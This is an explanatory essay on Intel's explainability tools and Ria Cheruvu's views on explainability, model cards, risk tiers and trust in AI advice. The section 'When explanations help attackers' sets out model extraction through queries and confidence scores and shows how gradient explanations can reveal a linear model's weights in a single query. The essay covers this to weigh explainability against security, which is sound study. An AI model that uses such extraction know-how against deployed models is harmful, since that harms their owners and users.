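Whether Intel Explainable AI Tools is still maintained is less clear. The latest release in Intel's notes is 1.2.0, tested on Python 3.9 and 3.10. Intel's *Installation* lists Python 3.10 and 3.11 and a newer version of Ubuntu, so somebody probably updated the project after that release. The documentation had no end-of-life notice in February 2026, but no firm evidence shows that anyone is maintaining the project in late 2026. Intel has been archiving other open-source projects amid restructuring and cost-cutting, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel shutters open-source evangelism program and archives key community projects* reports. A team that adopts the package now should be prepared to fix problems itself.

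## How Cheruvu places explainability within trustworthy AI

Deletion tests can show whether a heatmap reflects a model's behaviour, but Cheruvu's interviews are mostly about other questions, such as who needs the heatmap and what that person should do with it. She treats explainability as one of several things that make AI trustworthy, along with fairness, privacy, security and energy efficiency. She has warned that improving one can damage another.

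Intel's responsible AI programme, led by Lama Nachman, whom Cheruvu calls a mentor, takes a similar view. Nachman lists seven principles in *How Intel is Refining Its Approach to Responsible AI* that Intel's advisory councils apply when they review AI projects. One is transparency and explainability, and the others include human oversight, privacy and security. Nachman doesn't rank them, so reviewers have to decide what to do when two conflict.

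### Changes in emphasis from 2021 to 2024

The early *What That Means* episode, dated 3 March 2021 (Cyber Security Inside, 2021), was about deep learning and attacks on it. Explainability came up only near the end, as a possible weakness that attackers could use. By June 2022 Cheruvu was leading a team that developed trustworthy AI, according to QS's *How AI can benefit education and educators* (2022). In a second interview for Intel's security podcast that October, she discussed surveillance, bias, generated images, energy use and robots. When she talked about transparency, she mostly meant documenting where the training data came from, what the model does and where it fails.

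In February 2023 Cheruvu told Metis Strategy that ethical AI covers AI's harms and how to mitigate them, as well as its benefits and how to help the public see them accurately. She gave her fullest account of explainability that October, on another Intel podcast.

By late 2024, Cheruvu was saying less about explainability. In Mashable's *Intel’s 20-year-old AI ethicist, who graduated high school at 11* (2024), an interview that another website reposted on 25 November, she talked about consent, bias and "human centered" technology, by which she meant technology that empowers its users, but she didn't mention explainability by name. 2B Bolder Podcast's *Ria Cheruvu AI Architect, ML Engineer and Data Scientist* is undated, but is probably from December 2024 or soon after, since Cheruvu treated a Google announcement about quantum computing as recent news. In it, she said her current interests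 were human-centred AI and systems that adapt to their environment.

This may mean less than it seems to, because Mashable's interviewer chose the questions and didn't ask about explanations. The podcast's publisher also notes in Cyber Security Inside (2022) that the views are Cheruvu's own and not necessarily Intel's.

In the kit's README, OpenVINO's *Explainable AI*, the developers recommend an interview called "Building Ethical AI with Explainable AI". They may have been referring loosely to the similarly titled Metis Strategy episode, *Ethical AI: Intel's Ria Cheruvu on Building Trustworthy & Explainable AI Solutions*, but the wording differs enough that they could equally have meant a separate recording.

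Cheruvu has also given many talks. Her speaker biography in oneAPI (2023) lists appearances at the hacker conference DEF CON, TEDx, Women in Data Science, the QS EduData Summit and Intel Innovation, but not their topics. At the QS summit she spoke on education and curiosity, and at Intel Innovation she demonstrated Intel's chips and software on stage with the company's chief executive. She doesn't seem to have taught explanation methods at either. She also developed an ethical AI course for the online school Udacity, but the kit is the clearest example of her teaching practitioners how to explain a model.

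### Explanations for developers and for users

In the October 2023 interview, Cheruvu described two aims for explainability. The first is to demystify the model's workings, including its internal representations, the data it draws on and the importance of each feature. The second is to help an end user understand why the model made a decision. For the second aim, she mentioned a good user interface as well as saliency maps.

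One explanation will rarely serve both a system's developer and the person affected by its decision. Suppose a traffic camera's detector places a car in a bus lane and the driver gets a fine. A heatmap can help the developer check whether the detector relied on the car or on the tarmac. The driver wants to see the picture, learn which rule applied and find out how to appeal, so even a heatmap perfectly faithful to the model would be of little use to them.

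Much of what users want to know concerns the AI system as a whole rather than a single prediction. In 2022 Cheruvu said on Intel's podcast that people who interact with an AI system would like "a little manual" describing what it does and where it typically fails, and would want to know where their data goes. A customer talking to an interactive kiosk may wonder whether the company will use the recording against them, and Cheruvu thought the kiosk should answer that on the spot rather than send the customer to a website.

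An explanation of how a model works does not justify how it is used. Cheruvu gave the example of software that detects hard hats on workers. An employer might install it for safety and then use it to police the length of breaks, because it also shows when each worker is at a particular location. A saliency map centred on the hat would confirm that the detector works, but workers could still reasonably object to having their breaks monitored.

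Even developers can't always explain what their models do. Cheruvu recalled that her team showed an advanced image model a cat wrapped in a blanket, and it labelled the cat a kite or a burrito. She also discussed catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. To her knowledge, researchers knew that this happened but often didn't know why. A heatmap might show that the blanket led to the "burrito" label, but it wouldn't explain why training produced a network with that weakness.

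### Model cards, measurements and levels of risk

Cheruvu called model cards one of her favourite technical parts of ethical AI. She argued on Intel's podcast in 2023 that a card makes developers state the model's intention, its core assumptions, how they built it and what they will use it for. She then asked how to keep tools from spreading beyond their original purpose, using the example of object detection, which she said makes sense for managing queues or automating a checkout.

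A model card can't prevent that, but it gives an employee, customer or regulator a record of the intended use to compare with the actual use. If the card for the hard-hat detector specifies safety checks, the employer will find it harder to claim that the system was always meant to time breaks.

Documentation takes time, though, as Cheruvu acknowledged in 2022. She said researchers often publish models without sharing the data to avoid a lengthy review and get their results out before someone else does. She admitted to having done it herself. Researchers face the same pressures when deciding whether to write a voluntary model card.

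Cheruvu also wants to turn ethical principles into measurable quantities. Her examples were a restaurant robot that scores very well on its performance metrics while bumping into tables, and automatic soap dispensers that worked for people with light skin but not for people with dark skin. Somebody watching would notice either problem. But a system that keeps learning after deployment can change at any time, and its operators can't keep pausing it to examine it thoroughly, so they need a number they can monitor.

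The soap dispenser's bias is easy to measure. If it worked for 98 of 100 light-skinned hands and 60 of 100 dark-skinned ones, the gap would be 38 percentage points, and engineers could track whether it shrank. Explainability is harder to measure. A deletion score addresses the developer's question of whether the map matches the model, but finding out whether users understood the explanation requires testing them. Cheruvu warned that optimising for one fairness metric can make another worse, and the same could happen with measures of explainability. A finely detailed map might score better on deletion but be harder for a layperson to read.

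Cheruvu advised starting small and building up. She described a tool that automatically replaced gender-specific words in a text dataset with neutral ones and reported the changes. She then raised two objections herself, asking "Is that it?" and how anyone would know what effect the change had on the system. The second question is more important because a small fix is worth having if the team measures the model before and after, but otherwise it may only make the dataset look better.

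Cheruvu wanted the strictest safeguards for the riskiest uses. She argued that AI that helps decide who gets a job or a place in education should face tight constraints, while games and Instagram filters need far fewer. She praised the European Commission's proposed AI rules for sorting systems by risk. She also relayed colleagues' complaints about regulatory requirements that nobody can yet test. A legal duty to explain decisions could easily be untestable if the law didn't specify what counts as an adequate explanation.

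Sorting AI systems by use is sensible, but a system's use can change. The hard-hat detector can go from safety equipment to workplace surveillance without any change to the model. In 2023 Cheruvu gave content creation as an example of a lower-risk use, which is somewhat at odds with her concern a year earlier about deepfakes and machine-written news. A risk rating therefore needs review whenever the use changes, and "content creation" is probably too broad a category for a single rating.

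### When explanations help attackers

Cheruvu's most distinctive point is that explainability and security can conflict. In the March 2021 interview for Intel, she described model extraction, in which an attacker sends queries to a model, collects its outputs and confidence scores, and uses them to build a copy. This is easier if the attacker already knows the type of network, perhaps from the system's documentation. She said an explainable system lets attackers learn still more. By the same reasoning, a detailed model card could also help them.

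Simple algebra shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model computes a score from n features:

y = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b

Somebody who sees only the scores has n + 1 unknowns, the n weights and b. Each query provides one equation, so they need n + 1 well-chosen queries. If the service also explains each score by returning the gradient, a single query gives all n weights, and the score then gives b. With 30 features, the explanation cuts the number of queries from 31 to one.

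This is close to the worst case. A neural network isn't linear, so its gradient describes it only near the image in question, and someone copying the network would still need many queries. A 7-by-7 heatmap also reveals much less than exact gradients do.

The risk also depends on the explanation method. Anyone who can query the model and see its scores could make a black-box map, such as one from RISE. Publishing the map mainly saves them extra queries, which helps them only if the service limits queries or charges for them. White-box maps are riskier because they use internal values that outsiders can't observe directly.

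The training data may also need to be kept secret. In 2022 Cheruvu agreed with her host that developers should disclose how much of their data is synthetic, but added that more detail about those samples could help a malicious person construct inputs to match. ML Anthology's *Lakkaraju, Himabindu* page lists a 2024 workshop paper by Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju on the privacy risks of post-hoc explanations.

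In Cheruvu's best example, the person trying to deceive the AI system is a patient rather than a hacker. The system records whether the patient has taken their medication and reports this to their family and healthcare provider. The patient hasn't taken it but wants the system to record that they have. Cheruvu had already suggested that honest patients would gladly angle the bottle or turn on a light to help the system recognise it. Instructions for doing that would also help this patient convincingly fake taking the medication.

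Giving each audience only what it needs can ease the conflict. A bank could let its own auditors see full attributions and give a rejected applicant the main reasons in words. This fits Cheruvu's two aims, since developers and end users need different things. It works less well for the patient, who is entitled to an explanation but also has a motive to cheat. If the developers hide the conditions in which the system fails, honest patients lose useful information, and a determined cheat can still find those conditions by trial and error.

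The provider needs those details most. If an explanation shows that the system recognised a bottle but had no evidence of swallowing, the provider knows not to treat the record as proof. Explainability then improves security by exposing the gap the patient is exploiting.

Cheruvu didn't offer a general solution. She mentioned access control in passing, in a list of fixes that each lead to another problem, and concluded that teams with different expertise need to challenge one another. She also recommended red teaming, in which testers attack a system before real attackers do. A company could use it to measure this conflict by giving one group of testers the explanations and another only the outputs, then comparing how quickly each group fools or copies the model.

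### Explanations and trust

OpenVINO's developers write in their documentation that explainable AI "can help to build trust in AI". The editorial *Designing AI Using a Human-Centered Approach* (*IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, 2023) reports many critics' stronger claim that people can't trust an AI's results without knowing how it reached them.

This is doubtful as a description of how people behave. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted medical advice written by AI even when it was wrong. Many participants rated the AI's answers as at least as trustworthy as physicians' answers, according to MIT AgeLab's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*. The critics could still be right that people *shouldn't* trust an unexplained result. But if people already trust bad advice, more trust is the wrong goal, and an explanation has to help them tell good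 advice from bad.

The experiment compared sources of advice and didn't test explanations, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped participants catch the errors. There is some reason to worry that an explanation could make errors harder to catch. MIT AgeLab, drawing on work by Bélisle-Pipon, notes that people overestimate the competence of AI systems because the answers mimic human reasoning. A fluent explanation looks even more like reasoning, whether or not it matches what the model did.

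A fair test would therefore count right and wrong advice separately. Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is right 80 times. These invented figures show three possible outcomes:

| Condition | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |
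| Informative explanation | 76 | 6 | 82 | 90 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 80 to 92 but leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged. The informative one hardly affects acceptance but produces ten more correct decisions. If a survey measured only how much people trusted the model, the persuasive explanation could easily score higher. The 80 correct decisions in the first two rows are no more than people would get by always accepting the model's advice.

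Experts may make the same mistake. The saliency maps in OpenVINO's dog tutorial may have made its developers more confident in a faulty set-up, though they might have reached the same conclusion without the maps.

Several of Cheruvu's remarks point towards the informative kind of explanation. Her 2023 definition of ethical AI includes giving the public an accurate view of its benefits, which is a better goal than a favourable one. The manual she imagined for users would include the model's typical failures, which people need to know to reject a wrong output. In 2024 she told Mashable that people who work in AI are very cautious about adopting a tool unless they think it is useful, while outsiders mostly encounter hype.

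She also told Mashable that "there's only so much responsibility that a user can take on", and that developers and providers must shoulder some of it. She was talking about AI in general, but the point also applies to explanations. A patient reading medical advice at home usually can't check it, however clear the explanation is, so the developers have to find and fix as many errors as they can before the patient sees the advice.
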